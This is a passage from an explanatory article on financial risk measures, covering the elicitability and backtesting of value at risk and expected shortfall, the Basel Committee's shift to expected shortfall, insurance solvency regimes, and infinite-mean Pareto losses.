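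*Coherence and elicitability* (Ziegel, 2013) extended this result to all spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of sorted losses in which a larger loss never gets less weight than a smaller one. The plain average is the only elicitable measure among them. Gneiting thought that ES not being elicitable might partly explain why so few researchers had evaluated forecasts of it, and wrote that it remained unclear how anyone could compare such forecasts.

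### Scoring VaR and ES together

The risky loss in this example has a 50% VaR of 0, while the certain loss has a 50% VaR of 1. A forecaster who had to report both VaR and ES would therefore give different reports for the two losses, so the counterexample no longer works. Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel proved in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) that VaR and ES are jointly elicitable under mild conditions. Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely had proposed a joint score in 2014, but it required ES to stay below a fixed multiple of VaR, and nobody had formally proved that it worked.

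Many joint scores are possible. One of them builds on Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for ES. For a VaR forecast v and a loss L, define

R = v + (L − v)⁺ / (1−p).

As in their formula, the average of R is smallest when v is VaR, and it then equals ES. If m is the forecast of ES, the joint score is

(1{v ≥ L} − p) × (v − L) + e^(−m) × (R − m − 1).

The first term is the VaR score. For any given v, the expected value of the second term is smallest when m equals the average of R. This minimum is −e^(−m), which is lower when m is lower. The forecaster therefore wants the v that gives R its smallest average. That v is VaR, and the matching m is ES. This score is a special case of the general formula in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015).

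Position A, for example, has a 99% VaR of $1 million and an ES of $1.5 million. With amounts in millions of dollars and v = 1, R is 101 on a day with a loss of 2, which has a probability of 0.5%, and 1 on every other day. The table gives the second term of the score for three forecasts of ES, and lower values are better.

| ES forecast | Most days | Day with a loss of 2 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
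| 1 | −0.368 | 36.4 | −0.184 |
| 1.5 (correct) | −0.335 | 22.0 | −0.223 |
| 2 | −0.271 | 13.3 | −0.203 |

The correct forecast has the best expected score. But on every day without a $2 million loss, a forecaster who reports an ES of 1 scores better than one who reports the correct ES. About 29% of years have no such loss, and in those years the forecaster who understates ES has the better total score. Joint elicitability makes a fair comparison possible in the long run, but that can take many years when the losses that matter are rare.

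The regulator can also choose which function to use in the score's formula. Replacing e^(−m) with another suitable function gives a rule that is equally valid in theory but can rank imperfect forecasters differently. Fissler and colleagues call this choice a question of prime practical interest and leave it open.

### Testing an ES forecast directly

A bank can still check its ES without a scoring rule. Variance isn't elicitable either, as Emmer and colleagues point out, yet statisticians have long tested variances. Acerbi and Székely argued in 2014 that elicitability matters for comparing forecasting methods but not for testing whether one set of forecasts is correct.

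One of their tests combines the number of exceedances with their size. For T days, it uses the sum

Z = (1 / (T × (1−p))) × Σ (L_t × I_t / ES_t) − 1,

where I_t is 1 on days when the loss exceeds the VaR forecast and 0 on other days. (Acerbi and Székely use the opposite sign.) If both forecasts are correct, an exceedance has probability 1−p and an average size of ES, so the expected value of Z is zero. Z is positive if exceedances are too frequent, too large or both.

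Suppose a bank's model assumes that daily losses are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1 million. Its 97.5% VaR is $1.96 million and its ES is $2.34 million. Over 250 days, the model implies an average of 6.25 exceedances totaling $14.6 million. If the bank has nine exceedances totaling $26 million, Z is 26/14.6 − 1, or 0.78.

To judge whether 0.78 is unusually high, the analyst simulates thousands of 250-day years from the bank's own model and calculates Z for each. In this example, Z is above 0.7 in about 5% of years when the model is correct. Since 0.78 is above that threshold, the analyst would reject the model at the 5% level.

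The test detects some model errors more often than others. If the true standard deviation is $1.2 million instead of $1 million, Z exceeds 0.7 in about 77% of years. A test that rejects the model when there are six or more exceedances of the 99% VaR in a year detects the same error in about 64% of years. If exceedances are as frequent as the model implies but 50% larger on average, the expected value of Z is only 0.5, so one year of data would usually not reveal the error.

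Emmer and colleagues suggest a simpler check that doesn't need simulation. ES is an average of VaRs, so they approximate it with four:

ES_0.99 ≈ (VaR_0.99 + VaR_0.9925 + VaR_0.995 + VaR_0.9975) / 4.

The bank counts exceedances at each of the four levels. It treats the ES estimate as reliable if all four counts are acceptable and someone inspects the losses in the worst 0.25% of outcomes by hand to separate data errors from real losses.

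This average underestimates ES whenever VaR rises across the tail, because it uses the lowest VaR from each quarter of the tail. The gap is 5% for a normal distribution, 18% for a Pareto tail with an index of 3, and 30% for an index of 2. The approximation is therefore better suited to checking a model than to setting capital, though it is a weak check at the far end of the tail. A 250-day year contains an average of 0.6 losses beyond the 99.75% VaR, so most years have none to inspect manually. Emmer and colleagues accept that ES needs a much longer sample than VaR for the same level of certainty. More VaR levels would cover the tail more closely, but would also make it harder for the combined test to detect errors in a small sample.

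The analyst can also check the forecast in two steps, first checking VaR with its own score, then treating VaR as fixed and checking the average loss beyond it, for which the squared error is a suitable score. Emmer and colleagues call a quantity that can be checked in this way conditionally elicitable. The second step depends on the VaR forecast being right. If normally distributed losses have a standard deviation of 1 and the bank mistakes the 95% VaR for the 99% VaR, the average loss beyond its VaR is 2.06. That figure would pass the second step, although the 99% ES is 2.67. The joint score has the advantage of penalising both errors together.

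Some reinsurers, which insure other insurers, check the whole forecast distribution instead. Each day the analyst looks up the probability the model gave to a loss no larger than the one that occurred. If the model is right, these probabilities are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A model whose tail is too thin will produce too many values close to 1. Because this method uses every day's result, it can quickly reveal errors in the middle of the distribution. Checking the tail still depends on the few days with losses that large, and a model can fail because of errors in the middle that hardly affect ES.

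### Correct, or better than the alternative

These tests check whether a bank's forecasts are correct. Fissler and colleagues argue that regulators should often check whether the forecasts are better than those of a standard method. A bank that fails a test of correctness may have to switch to a standard method that would also have failed and could be worse than the bank's own model.

Fissler and colleagues compare two methods by calculating the average joint score of each over the same days, then dividing the difference between the averages by its standard error. A result well away from zero indicates that one method is better. The regulator has to decide what to do when the result is close to zero. It can accept the bank's model unless the data show that it is worse, or reject it unless the data show that it is better. The second policy puts the burden of proof on the bank. Fissler and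 colleagues liken it to drug regulation, where a company has to show that its product works.

One simulation applied both kinds of test to 10,000 years of 250 days each. The average return changed at random every day, and actual returns varied around it with a standard deviation of 1. The bank's model used that day's average, while the standard method ignored it and used a fixed normal distribution with a variance of 2, which is correct over the long run.

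The bank's model, which is correct in this setting, passed a conventional 99% VaR test in 89% of years and a conventional 97.5% ES test in 94%. In the comparative tests, it was significantly better than the standard method in 88% of years using VaR and in 87% using the joint score, and it was never significantly worse.

They then gave the bank the cruder model and made the better one the standard. The conventional tests still usually accepted the bank's model, because its exceedances are independent and have a probability of 1%, so the chance of four or fewer in a year is again 89%. The comparative tests can detect the difference, because swapping the two methods only reverses the sign of the result. In this example, a comparative backtest would usually stop a bank from ignoring useful information about tomorrow's risk, which a conventional one would allow.

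In a comparison, a poor model can beat a poor standard method, so a regulator that wants to know whether a bank's capital is adequate still needs to test whether the model is correct. Comparison is most useful for choosing between two models when neither is exactly right, as is usual.

### Expectiles and median shortfall

Some researchers have looked for a measure that is both subadditive and elicitable. Ziegel showed that, among coherent measures that depend only on the loss distribution, the only ones are expectiles. The expectile at level τ is the amount x for which

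τ × E[(L − x)⁺] = (1−τ) × E[(x − L)⁺].

The τ-expectile is coherent when τ is at least 1/2. An expectile x depends on how far losses fall above and below it, whereas the median depends only on the probabilities of larger and smaller losses. At τ = 0.99, the average excess above x is 1/99 of the average amount by which losses fall short of x. For the bond with a 4% chance of losing 100, the equation is 0.99 × 0.04 × (100 − x) = 0.01 × 0.96 × x, so the expectile is 80.5. The matching score is the squared error, multiplied by 0.99 if the loss is above the forecast and by 0.01 if it is below.

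Emmer and colleagues object that expectiles are harder to interpret than VaR or ES and that they can give a diversification discount even when there is no diversification. Suppose that one position loses 100 in any recession, with a probability of 4%, and another loses 100 only in a severe recession, with a probability of 1%. The second position loses money only when the first does too. Their 0.99 expectiles are 80.5 and 50, or 130.5 in total, but the expectile of the two together is 101.5, which is 22% lower. The 99% ES is 100 for each position and 200 for both, so it gives no discount.

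Expectiles don't solve the estimation problem either. For a fat tail with an index of 3, Daouia and Stupfler's formulas show that the simplest estimate of an expectile has half the relative variance of the corresponding estimate of ES at the same level. But the expectile is also much smaller than ES at that level, and the variance of its estimate also becomes infinite when the tail index falls to 2.

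Using median shortfall means giving up subadditivity instead. Because median shortfall is VaR at a higher level, the VaR score and the exceedance count both work for it. Kou and Peng derive it from five axioms from the theory of choice under uncertainty. Under the most important axiom, if X has less risk than Y, mixing each in the same proportions with a third loss Z must not reverse the order, as long as all three losses rise and fall together. Kou and Peng prove that only two kinds of elicitable measure satisfy their axioms, the average loss and median shortfall.

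They also answer the complaint that median shortfall ignores the worst half of the tail by noting that ES can fail to reveal a huge loss too. But ES stays the same only if the probability of the loss falls as fast as its excess over VaR grows. The 97.5% median shortfall, which is the 98.75% VaR, stays the same even if the loss grows a thousandfold while its probability remains at 1%. A trader with a median shortfall limit could sell insurance against such an event just as easily as one with a VaR limit.

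The next table compares the candidates.

| Measure | Always subadditive | No discount for losses that rise and fall together | Elicitable by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median shortfall | No | Yes | Yes |
| ES | Yes | Yes | No, but with VaR |
| Expectile above the average | Yes | No | Yes |
| Average loss | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ziegel's result on spectral measures means that no tail measure can have a "yes" in every column. The average loss can, but a regulator who used it would require no capital for a position that is expected to break even, however large its possible losses. Kou and Peng choose median shortfall because they put more weight on elicitability and robustness. Emmer and colleagues choose ES because they consider its problems with estimation and backtesting manageable. Their case is stronger for a bank with a long record and a tail index well above 2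 than for one with a year of data or an index close to 2. In 2002, Yamai and Yoshiba found that ES captured tail risk and rewarded diversification better than VaR, but that its estimates were less stable.

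## How the Basel rules moved to expected shortfall

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree on minimum standards for banks, chose VaR in 1996 and switched to ES in 2016. Its standards have no legal force until a country or the EU adopts them, so they can take effect years late or in an altered form.

### Three times VaR

The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) describes the first version of the rules. A bank with an approved model calculates its 99% VaR every day for price moves over ten trading days, using at least a year of past data. Its capital for market risk is the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average VaR over the preceding 60 business days, so the previous day's VaR sets the requirement only when it is more than three times that average.

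Banks could calculate a one-day VaR and scale it up to ten days. If daily results are independent, the variance of a ten-day result is ten times that of a one-day result, so the standard deviation is √10, or about 3.16, times as large. A one-day VaR of $10 million becomes a ten-day VaR of $31.6 million, and multiplying that by three gives a capital requirement of about $95 million.

Many banks thought a multiplier of three was too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need none. The Basel Committee replied that losses can build up over a long period of bad markets and that the models had known weaknesses. Price changes have fat tails, volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, and many models simplify the valuation of options. In December the Basel Committee (1996) confirmed the multiplier after trials on the actual portfolios of several major banks. Even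 with the multiplier, the models generally produced lower capital requirements than the standardised approach, in which the regulator sets the formulas and weights.

The Committee presented the multiplier of three as a judgement, but a simple bound gives nearly the same number. For any symmetric loss distribution with an average of zero and standard deviation σ, Chebyshev's inequality implies that the chance of a loss of kσ or more is at most 1/(2k²). Setting this equal to 1% gives k = 7.07, which is 3.04 times the 2.33 for a normal distribution. A bank that knows its standard deviation but wrongly assumes a normal distribution will therefore rarely have a true VaR much more than three times its estimate.

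The Committee already knew about fat tails in 1996, but it dealt with them by multiplying VaR instead of measuring the losses beyond it. Multiplying VaR does little to account for a loss that VaR leaves out altogether. Position B has a 0.5% chance of losing $2 billion, but its 99% VaR is $1 million, and tripling that gives only $3 million.

### Stressed VaR

The 1996 overview also warned that a one-year record could produce a very low measure of risk if the year fell in an unusually long calm period. Many banks had such a record when the financial crisis began in 2007.

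In July 2009 the Basel Committee acknowledged that most banks' trading losses in the crisis had been significantly higher than the minimum capital requirements. It added a second charge based on stressed VaR, which a bank calculates for its current portfolio using data from a one-year period of significant losses. If a bank's ordinary VaR is $10 million, its stressed VaR is $25 million, and each is multiplied by three, its requirement rises from $30 million to $105 million.

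The Committee also wanted capital requirements to fluctuate less with the market. Requirements based only on recent data rise just after prices fall, and banks may have to sell assets into a falling market to meet them. Stressed VaR uses data from a past crisis, so it changes little when a new one starts.

The 2009 changes raised average trading-book capital requirements to two or three times their previous level, according to DerivSource's report on the Basel Committee's impact study. The increase varied widely between banks, and the figure excludes the correlation trading portfolio, which contains certain complex credit derivatives. The Committee later said that the 2009 package responded to the most pressing problems but left several structural ones unaddressed. The rules still relied on VaR and still assumed that a bank could exit any position in ten days.

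### Tail risk and coherence

The Basel Committee first proposed the switch to expected shortfall in May 2012, in *Fundamental review of the trading book*. It asked banks what obstacles they expected, including whether expected shortfall could be backtested reliably. The Committee published a second consultation paper in October 2013 and the final standard in January 2016. *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* lists the shift to "an expected shortfall measure of risk under stress" among the standard's main features.

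The Basel Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) replaced the 2016 text before banks had to apply it. The new rules were due to take effect in January 2022, but in March 2020 the Committee postponed the date to January 2023.

The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book*, its summary of the 2013 proposals, presents ES as a way to capture tail losses better. The Committee gave less prominence to the coherence argument, although one of its working groups had covered VaR's failure to be subadditive in a 2011 review of the academic literature.

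The standard also suggests that coherence was a secondary concern, because it still uses VaR for one important risk. *Calculation of RWA for market risk*, the Basel Committee's current text, requires a bank to use a one-year VaR at the 99.9% level to measure the risk that borrowers in its trading book default. VaR is most likely to penalise diversification when losses come from defaults, as it did for the two independent bonds, so if the Committee had cared mainly about subadditivity, it would have replaced VaR here first.

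### Why 97.5%

The proposals also lowered the confidence level, as Models and Risk's *An evaluation of the Basel III market risk proposals* (2013) notes, from 99% to 97.5%. For normally distributed losses with an average of zero, this almost exactly cancels the effect of changing the measure. The 99% VaR is 2.326 standard deviations. The 97.5% ES is the height of the bell curve at its 97.5% quantile, divided by the tail probability:

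0.05845 / 0.025 = 2.338 standard deviations.

The difference is half a percent. For a Pareto tail, the ratio of the new measure to the old one is

ES_0.975 / VaR_0.99 = 2.5^(−1/a) × a/(a−1).

| Loss distribution | 97.5% ES compared with 99% VaR |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.5% higher |
| Pareto, a = 4 | 6% higher |
| Pareto, a = 3 | 11% higher |
| Pareto, a = 2 | 26% higher |
| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 63% higher |

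Share indices often have a tail index of around 3, so moving from 99% VaR to 97.5% ES raises the measured risk of an ordinary share portfolio by roughly a tenth. The move makes far more difference when a large loss lies just beyond the VaR level. Positions A and B have the same 99% VaR, but the 97.5% ES is $1.2 million for A and $400.8 million for B.

These figures depend on the distribution in the bank's model, which may differ from the true one. ES makes a bank hold capital against extreme losses only if the bank's model includes them. A bank that assumes normal losses would hold almost the same capital after the switch as before it, however fat the real tail is.

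### From a ten-day loss to a capital requirement

The current calculation has several steps, and most of them change the result more than the choice between VaR and ES does. To illustrate the steps, suppose a bank owns shares in large companies and bonds issued by financially strong ones. Its only risks are changes in share prices and in the bonds' credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand for lending to a company instead of a government.

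The bank first calculates a 97.5% ES for losses over ten days. It must use actual ten-day price moves, whereas the 1996 rules let it scale up from one day. The ten-day periods may overlap, so a year of 250 trading days contains 241 of them, and ES is roughly the average loss over the worst six. Those six can easily all include the same crash, and their average then contains much less information than the average of six separate losses would. In the example, the ten-day ES is $10 million for the whole portfolio and $6 million for the bonds alone.

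The bank then allows for the time it would need to sell or hedge each position in a stressed market. The standard assigns every risk factor, such as a share price or an exchange rate, a liquidity horizon:

| Risk factor | Liquidity horizon |
|---|---|
| Share price, large company | 10 days |
| Share price, small company | 20 days |
| Credit spread, financially strong company | 40 days |
| Credit spread, weaker company | 60 days |
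| Volatility of credit spreads | 120 days |

The formula is

ES = √[ Σ ES_10(j)² × (LH_j − LH_{j−1}) / 10 ].

The horizons LH_1 to LH_5 are 10, 20, 40, 60 and 120 days, and LH_0 is zero. ES_10(j) is the ten-day ES when only the risk factors with a horizon of at least LH_j move. In the example, everything can move in the first term, only the credit spreads can move in the next two, and the last two terms are zero. In millions of dollars, the result is

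√(10² × 1 + 6² × 1 + 6² × 2) = √208 = 14.4.

In effect, the bank loses money on both holdings for ten days and then sells the shares, but can't sell the bonds for another 30 days. The formula adds squares because the variances of independent periods add up, and because ES is a fixed multiple of the standard deviation when losses are normal with mean zero. If losses have fat tails, or if one bad fortnight makes another more likely, the formula is only an approximation.

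Next comes the calibration to stress. The bank has to find the worst 12-month period for its current portfolio in a record that goes back at least to 2007. Some risk factors have no data that old, so the bank repeats the calculation with a reduced set that does, and scales the answer up:

ES = ES_reduced, stress × (ES_full, current / ES_reduced, current).

The ratio in brackets can't be less than 1. The reduced set must also produce at least 75% of the full ES on average over 12 weeks, so a bank can't leave out most of its risk. If the full ES on current data is $14.4 million, and the reduced set gives $12 million on current data and $36 million on data from the crisis, the stressed ES is 36 × 14.4/12 = $43.2 million. This calculation assumes that the missing factors would make up the same share of the risk in a crisis as they do today, which is a weak assumption for new products that haven't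 been through a crisis.

The bank must then give up part of the benefit of diversification. In 1995 the Committee proposed that banks add up separate VaR figures for interest rates, exchange rates, shares and commodities, with no credit for offsets between them. In 1996 it let them use their own measured correlations. Under the current rule, which is halfway between the two, a bank calculates one ES for the whole portfolio and one for each of five classes of risk, then averages the portfolio figure with the sum of the class figures. If the stressed ES is $43.2 million for the whole portfolio, $24 million for the shares and $36 million for the bonds, the class figures sum to $60 million and the average is (43.2 + 60)/2 = $51.6 million.

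When the portfolio's loss is the sum of the losses in the different classes, the sum of their ES figures is the highest ES the portfolio could have, because ES is subadditive. The bank is therefore averaging its own estimate with the worst case for correlation. A sum of VaRs would not give such an upper limit on the portfolio's VaR.

### Risk factors with too little data

A bank can include a risk factor in its ES model only if it has enough real prices for that factor, from trades or firm offers to trade. It needs at least 100 such prices in a year, or at least 24 with no 90-day period containing fewer than four. For every other factor, the bank calculates the loss in a stress scenario at least as severe as the 97.5% ES over a period of stress, with a horizon of at least 20 days. If the supervisor accepts none of the bank's scenarios, the bank must use the largest possible loss.

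For most of these factors, the charges combine as

√[ (0.6 × ΣS)² + (1 − 0.6²) × ΣS² ],

where ΣS is the sum of the separate charges and ΣS² is the sum of their squares. Two charges of $10 million each give $16.5 million, compared with $20 million for a simple sum and $14.1 million if the two factors were independent. The formula is equivalent to assuming a correlation of 0.36 between every pair.

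The basic multiplier is now 1.5 instead of 3, and the bank applies it to the 60-day average of the ES part but not to these extra charges. If the example's figures are the same every day, the requirement is as follows.

| Stage of the calculation | $ million |
|---|---|
| Ten-day ES | 10.0 |
| With liquidity horizons | 14.4 |
| In a period of stress | 43.2 |
| With limited diversification | 51.6 |
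| Multiplied by 1.5 | 77.4 |
| With two factors that have too little data | 93.9 |

If losses are normally distributed, starting from the 99% VaR instead of the 97.5% ES would lower the first figure from $10 million to $9.95 million and the last from $93.9 million to $93.5 million. The stress period alone triples the requirement. Much of what banks call the move to expected shortfall is therefore a change in which data they use and how long they assume they will be unable to sell.

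### A backtest that still counts VaR exceedances

Although ES determines the capital requirement, the backtest uses VaR. Every day the bank calculates a one-day 99% VaR from recent data and compares it with that day's result. It does this both for the actual profit or loss and for the profit or loss it would have had without any new trades, and the higher number of exceedances over 250 days counts. That number decides the multiplier:

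| Exceedances in 250 days | Multiplier in the 1996 rules | Multiplier in the current standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 |

When the Committee was drafting the rule, many people thought ES might be impossible to backtest because it isn't elicitable by itself. Carver reported in *Back-testing expected shortfall* that regulators thought it was enough to keep testing VaR, but that this doesn't test the tail, which was the main reason for changing the measure. Researchers have since developed direct tests of ES and joint scores for VaR and ES, so the difficulty of backtesting ES is now a much weaker reason for testing VaR instead.

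A more lasting difficulty is that a bank's daily results can't confirm or refute the ES in the capital rule. This ES estimates the current portfolio's tail losses under the conditions of the worst year since at least 2007, assuming that some positions can't be sold or hedged for up to 120 days. Supervisors therefore need a separate one-day forecast based on current conditions. That forecast could be an ES, but 250 days contain only about six losses beyond the 97.5% VaR, which leaves little data to test it. Counting how often losses exceed VaR is crude, but it requires no assumption about how large those losses should be.

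The multiplier only partly removes the incentive to understate risk. Suppose losses are normal and a bank's estimates are all 12% too low, so that its true chance of an exceedance is 2% a day. Its multiplier will average about 1.66, compared with 1.53 for a bank with an accurate model, but its expected requirement for the ES part will still be about 4% lower. And a model with the right 99% VaR but far too thin a tail beyond it would pass the backtest as often as a perfect model.

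Individual trading desks must also pass a test at a second confidence level, 97.5%. A desk loses permission to use the model if, in a year, its losses exceed the 99% VaR more than 12 times or the 97.5% VaR more than 30 times. A correct model would average 2.5 and 6.25 exceedances, so only a very bad one fails. Desks must also show that the model explains their daily profits and losses. This test can reveal missing risk factors but provides little information about extreme losses.

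The Basel Committee accepts that standard backtesting is impossible for default risk, because a loss beyond a one-year 99.9% VaR should occur once in a thousand years. Banks have to rely on stress tests and other indirect checks.

### Where the rule applies in December 2026

Canada and Japan had adopted the new market-risk standard by 2024, and Switzerland followed in 2025. The United States, the EU and the UK, where many of the largest trading banks are based, have been slower.

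The Federal Reserve and two other US agencies issued a proposal on 19 March 2026. According to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), the proposal would replace the VaR-based measure with an ES-based one that "better accounts for tail risk", and would add liquidity horizons. The market-risk rules would apply to the largest banking groups, and to others whose trading activity exceeds $5 billion or is at least 10% of total assets. The agencies asked for comments by 18 June.

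The package replaced a controversial 2023 proposal that the agencies withdrew (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). It set no deadline for banks to comply. Bautzer and Wilkes reported in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (2026) that without a deadline, risk teams would struggle to get money and staff for the work.

The US rule is not yet final, and for now US banks still use VaR and stressed VaR. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that the Fed expected to finalise the Basel measures shortly, but that the Fed gave no date.

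In June 2025 the European Commission postponed the EU's version for the second time, to January 2027, citing delays elsewhere and the risk of putting European banks at a disadvantage. In November 2025 it consulted on further relief for up to three years, including a multiplier to limit the increase in banks' requirements. The Commission can make such changes temporarily by itself, but permanent ones need new legislation. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority chose January 2027 for most of the Basel package, but in July 2025 it proposed delaying the new internal models approach until January 2028.

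Even where the standard is in force, ES directly determines capital only for trading desks with an approved model. Banks have good reasons not to apply for one. A bank that models even one desk must also calculate the standardised requirement for all its desks. The Basel Committee notes that the modelled requirement could take up to 63 ES calculations a day if banks were not allowed to update part of the calculation weekly. If modelling saves little capital, using the standardised approach for every desk is cheaper, and the bank's capital requirement then depends on the regulator's weights instead of the bank's own estimate of the tail.

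### Two insurance regimes

European insurance regulators are split between the two measures. Solvency II, which has applied in the EU since 2016, sets an insurer's required capital at its 99.5% VaR over one year, with the aim that the insurer fails to meet its obligations in at most one year in 200. The Swiss Solvency Test, compulsory since 2011, uses the 99% ES over one year.

With normal losses, the 99.5% VaR is 2.576 standard deviations and the 99% ES is 2.665, so the Swiss figure is 3.5% higher. With a Pareto tail, it is 19% higher if the tail index is 3 and 41% higher if the index is 2. The EU has nevertheless recognised the Swiss regime as equivalent to its own since 2015, although that decision covers supervision as a whole and not just this formula.

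The two measures differ most for an insurer exposed to a single rare disaster. Suppose an insurer's only risk is a flood that has a 0.4% chance of happening in any year and would cost it €1 billion. Its 99.5% VaR is zero, but its 99% ES is €400 million, because the flood accounts for 0.4 percentage points of the worst 1% of outcomes. The Swiss rule therefore requires the insurer to hold capital against the flood, though not enough to pay for it.

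Neither regulator can check such figures against experience as a bank supervisor does by counting daily exceedances. An insurer has one annual result a year, so over 50 years it should expect 0.25 exceedances of a 99.5% VaR. Insurers depend on models of storms, earthquakes and claims, and the Swiss measure is more sensitive to the models' assumptions about the far tail. The 99% ES is 1.9 times the 99.5% VaR for a Pareto tail index of 1.5, 5.9 times for an index of 1.1, and infinite for an index of 1.

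## Losses with no finite average

The Swiss insurance formula gives an infinite ES at a tail index of 1 because such a loss has no finite average. ES is infinite at every confidence level for any Pareto loss with an index of 1 or less, while VaR stays finite. Researchers have estimated indices in this range for fraud, nuclear accidents and cyber attacks, so people who manage those risks have to make decisions without a finite average loss.

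### Why the average does not settle

The 99% ES averages the VaRs over the worst 1% of outcomes. The next table shows how much each part of that tail adds to the average.

| Part of the tail | a = 2 | a = 1 | a = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 13.7 | 230 | 90,000 |
| From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 4.3 | 230 | 900,000 |
| From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1.4 | 230 | 9,000,000 |

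With an index of 2, each row adds about a third as much as the row above, and the total approaches 20. With an index of 1, every row adds 230, and with an index of 1/2, each row adds ten times as much as the row above, so both totals grow without limit. Raising the confidence level doesn't make them finite, because it removes rows from the top of the table but leaves infinitely many below. VaR depends on a single point of the distribution, so the 99% VaR is finite for all three indexes, at 10, 100 and 10,000 respectively.

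These losses can come from a simple formula. Chen and Wang (2024) point out in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that one divided by a random number between 0 and 1 has no finite average. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the result is the Pareto loss with a = 1.

A simulation can hide the problem, because any finite list of results has an average. With a = 1/2, the worst 1% of 1,000 draws typically average about a third of a million, while the worst 1% of 100,000 draws typically average about 35 million. Adding draws therefore tends to make the estimate larger rather than more accurate.

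### Pooling makes large losses more likely

VaR is finite for these losses, but it penalises diversification. For two independent Pareto losses X and Y with a = 1/2, there is an exact formula:

P(X + Y > x) = 2√(x−1) / x, for x ≥ 2.

Setting this probability equal to 1% gives a 99% VaR of 39,999 for the pair. Each loss alone has a VaR of 10,000, so the pair's VaR is almost exactly twice the sum of the separate VaRs. The pair's VaR also exceeds the sum outside the far tail, and at the 50% level it is 1.87 times the sum.

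Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, studied independent Pareto losses with the same distribution and an index of 1 or less. They proved that a weighted average of two or more such losses, with positive weights that add up to one, is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given level above the smallest possible loss.

The case of two losses with a = 1 shows why. Suppose that two insurers each face one such loss and agree to split both equally. Each insurer's payment exceeds x whenever at least one of the losses exceeds 2x − 1, because the other loss is at least 1. The chance of this is

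1 − (1 − 1/(2x−1))² = (4x−3) / (2x−1)²,

which is greater than 1/x for every x above 1. An insurer that kept its own loss would have a 10% chance of paying more than 10. In the pool the chance is 11.5%. Splitting the losses makes each one smaller for the insurer but also makes the insurer pay more often, and with a tail this fat the second effect is stronger.

Any Pareto loss with an index a below 1 can be obtained by raising a Pareto loss with a = 1 to a power greater than 1. Averaging losses after raising them to such a power never gives less than raising their average to that power, so the result also holds for these fatter tails. Chen and colleagues extend it to some losses that tend to offset each other, and to catastrophes that cause no loss in most years.

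If identically distributed losses have a finite mean, a weighted average of them has the same mean as a single loss. There must then be some amount that the weighted average is no more likely to exceed than a single loss is.

The theorem shows that VaR's lack of subadditivity can reflect a real increase in risk. Pooling infinite-mean Pareto losses raises the chance of failure at any given level of capital, and VaR correctly rises. In the two-bond example, VaR was misleading because an investor could lower it by choosing a holding with a much greater chance of total loss.

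Insurance depends on sharing risks, so the result also matters for the insurance market. In a model that Chen and Wang describe, insurers who face these losses may swap whole risks but never split them. If the losses have finite averages and the insurers use ES, they share the risks in proportion to what each brought to the market. The conclusion reverses for profits. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* that spreading money across more projects with such profits benefits every investor who prefers more money to less, including those who don't mind risk.

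### Fraud, failed systems and other bank losses

Much of the evidence comes from banks' operational losses, which result from failures of processes, people or systems, or from outside events. They range from the cost of small clerical errors to the $6 billion that Société Générale lost through fraudulent trading. Under Basel II, banks could use almost any method to model these losses, but they had to report a 99.9% VaR over one year.

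In 2004 Marco Moscadelli analysed about 47,000 operational losses that the Basel Committee had collected from 89 banks. He divided them into eight business lines and estimated a tail index for each, with results between 0.7 and 1.2. Six of the estimates were below 1, which implies an infinite mean, but the evidence for this was statistically significant in only two lines by Chen and Wang's count and three by Cirillo and Taleb's.

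*Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk* (Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) describes the problems that such heavy-tailed data cause for diversification between losses, for the statistical methods used for the tail, and for risk management in general. In the LDA, or loss distribution approach, a bank models how often losses occur and how large they are. When losses are this heavy-tailed, a single one can ruin the bank. If many independent losses have a tail index of 1/2, their total is on average only about twice the largest one, so the bank can't treat its annual total as the sum of many small, predictable amounts.

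Adding more business lines doesn't restore a finite average either. The fattest tail dominates the total, so if one line's losses have an infinite mean, the bank's total losses do too.

Chen and Wang collect similar estimates from other fields:

| Loss | Estimated tail index |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Detected fraud in firms | 0.65 |
| Wildfire suppression costs in Alberta | about 0.85 |
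| Earthquake losses | 0.6 to 1.5 |

They also report that a standard document for the Swiss Solvency Test gives most major damage losses a default index between 1 and 2, and some aircraft insurance an index of exactly 1. The test uses ES, so an index of 1 would make the required capital infinite unless something limits the loss.

### Extrapolating past the largest loss

A 99.9% VaR usually lies near or beyond the largest loss in a bank's own records. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that Moscadelli used, offers a way to estimate it. Its main theorem says that, for nearly all common continuous distributions, the losses above a high enough threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

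P(L > x, given that L > u) ≈ (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ).

Here β sets the scale. When the tail is fat, ξ is 1/a, so a larger ξ means a fatter tail. The analyst chooses a threshold, often one that leaves about 5% of the losses above it, and fits ξ and β to those losses. If n_u of the n losses are above the threshold, multiplying the formula by n_u/n gives the chance that any loss exceeds x. Setting that equal to 1−p and solving for x gives

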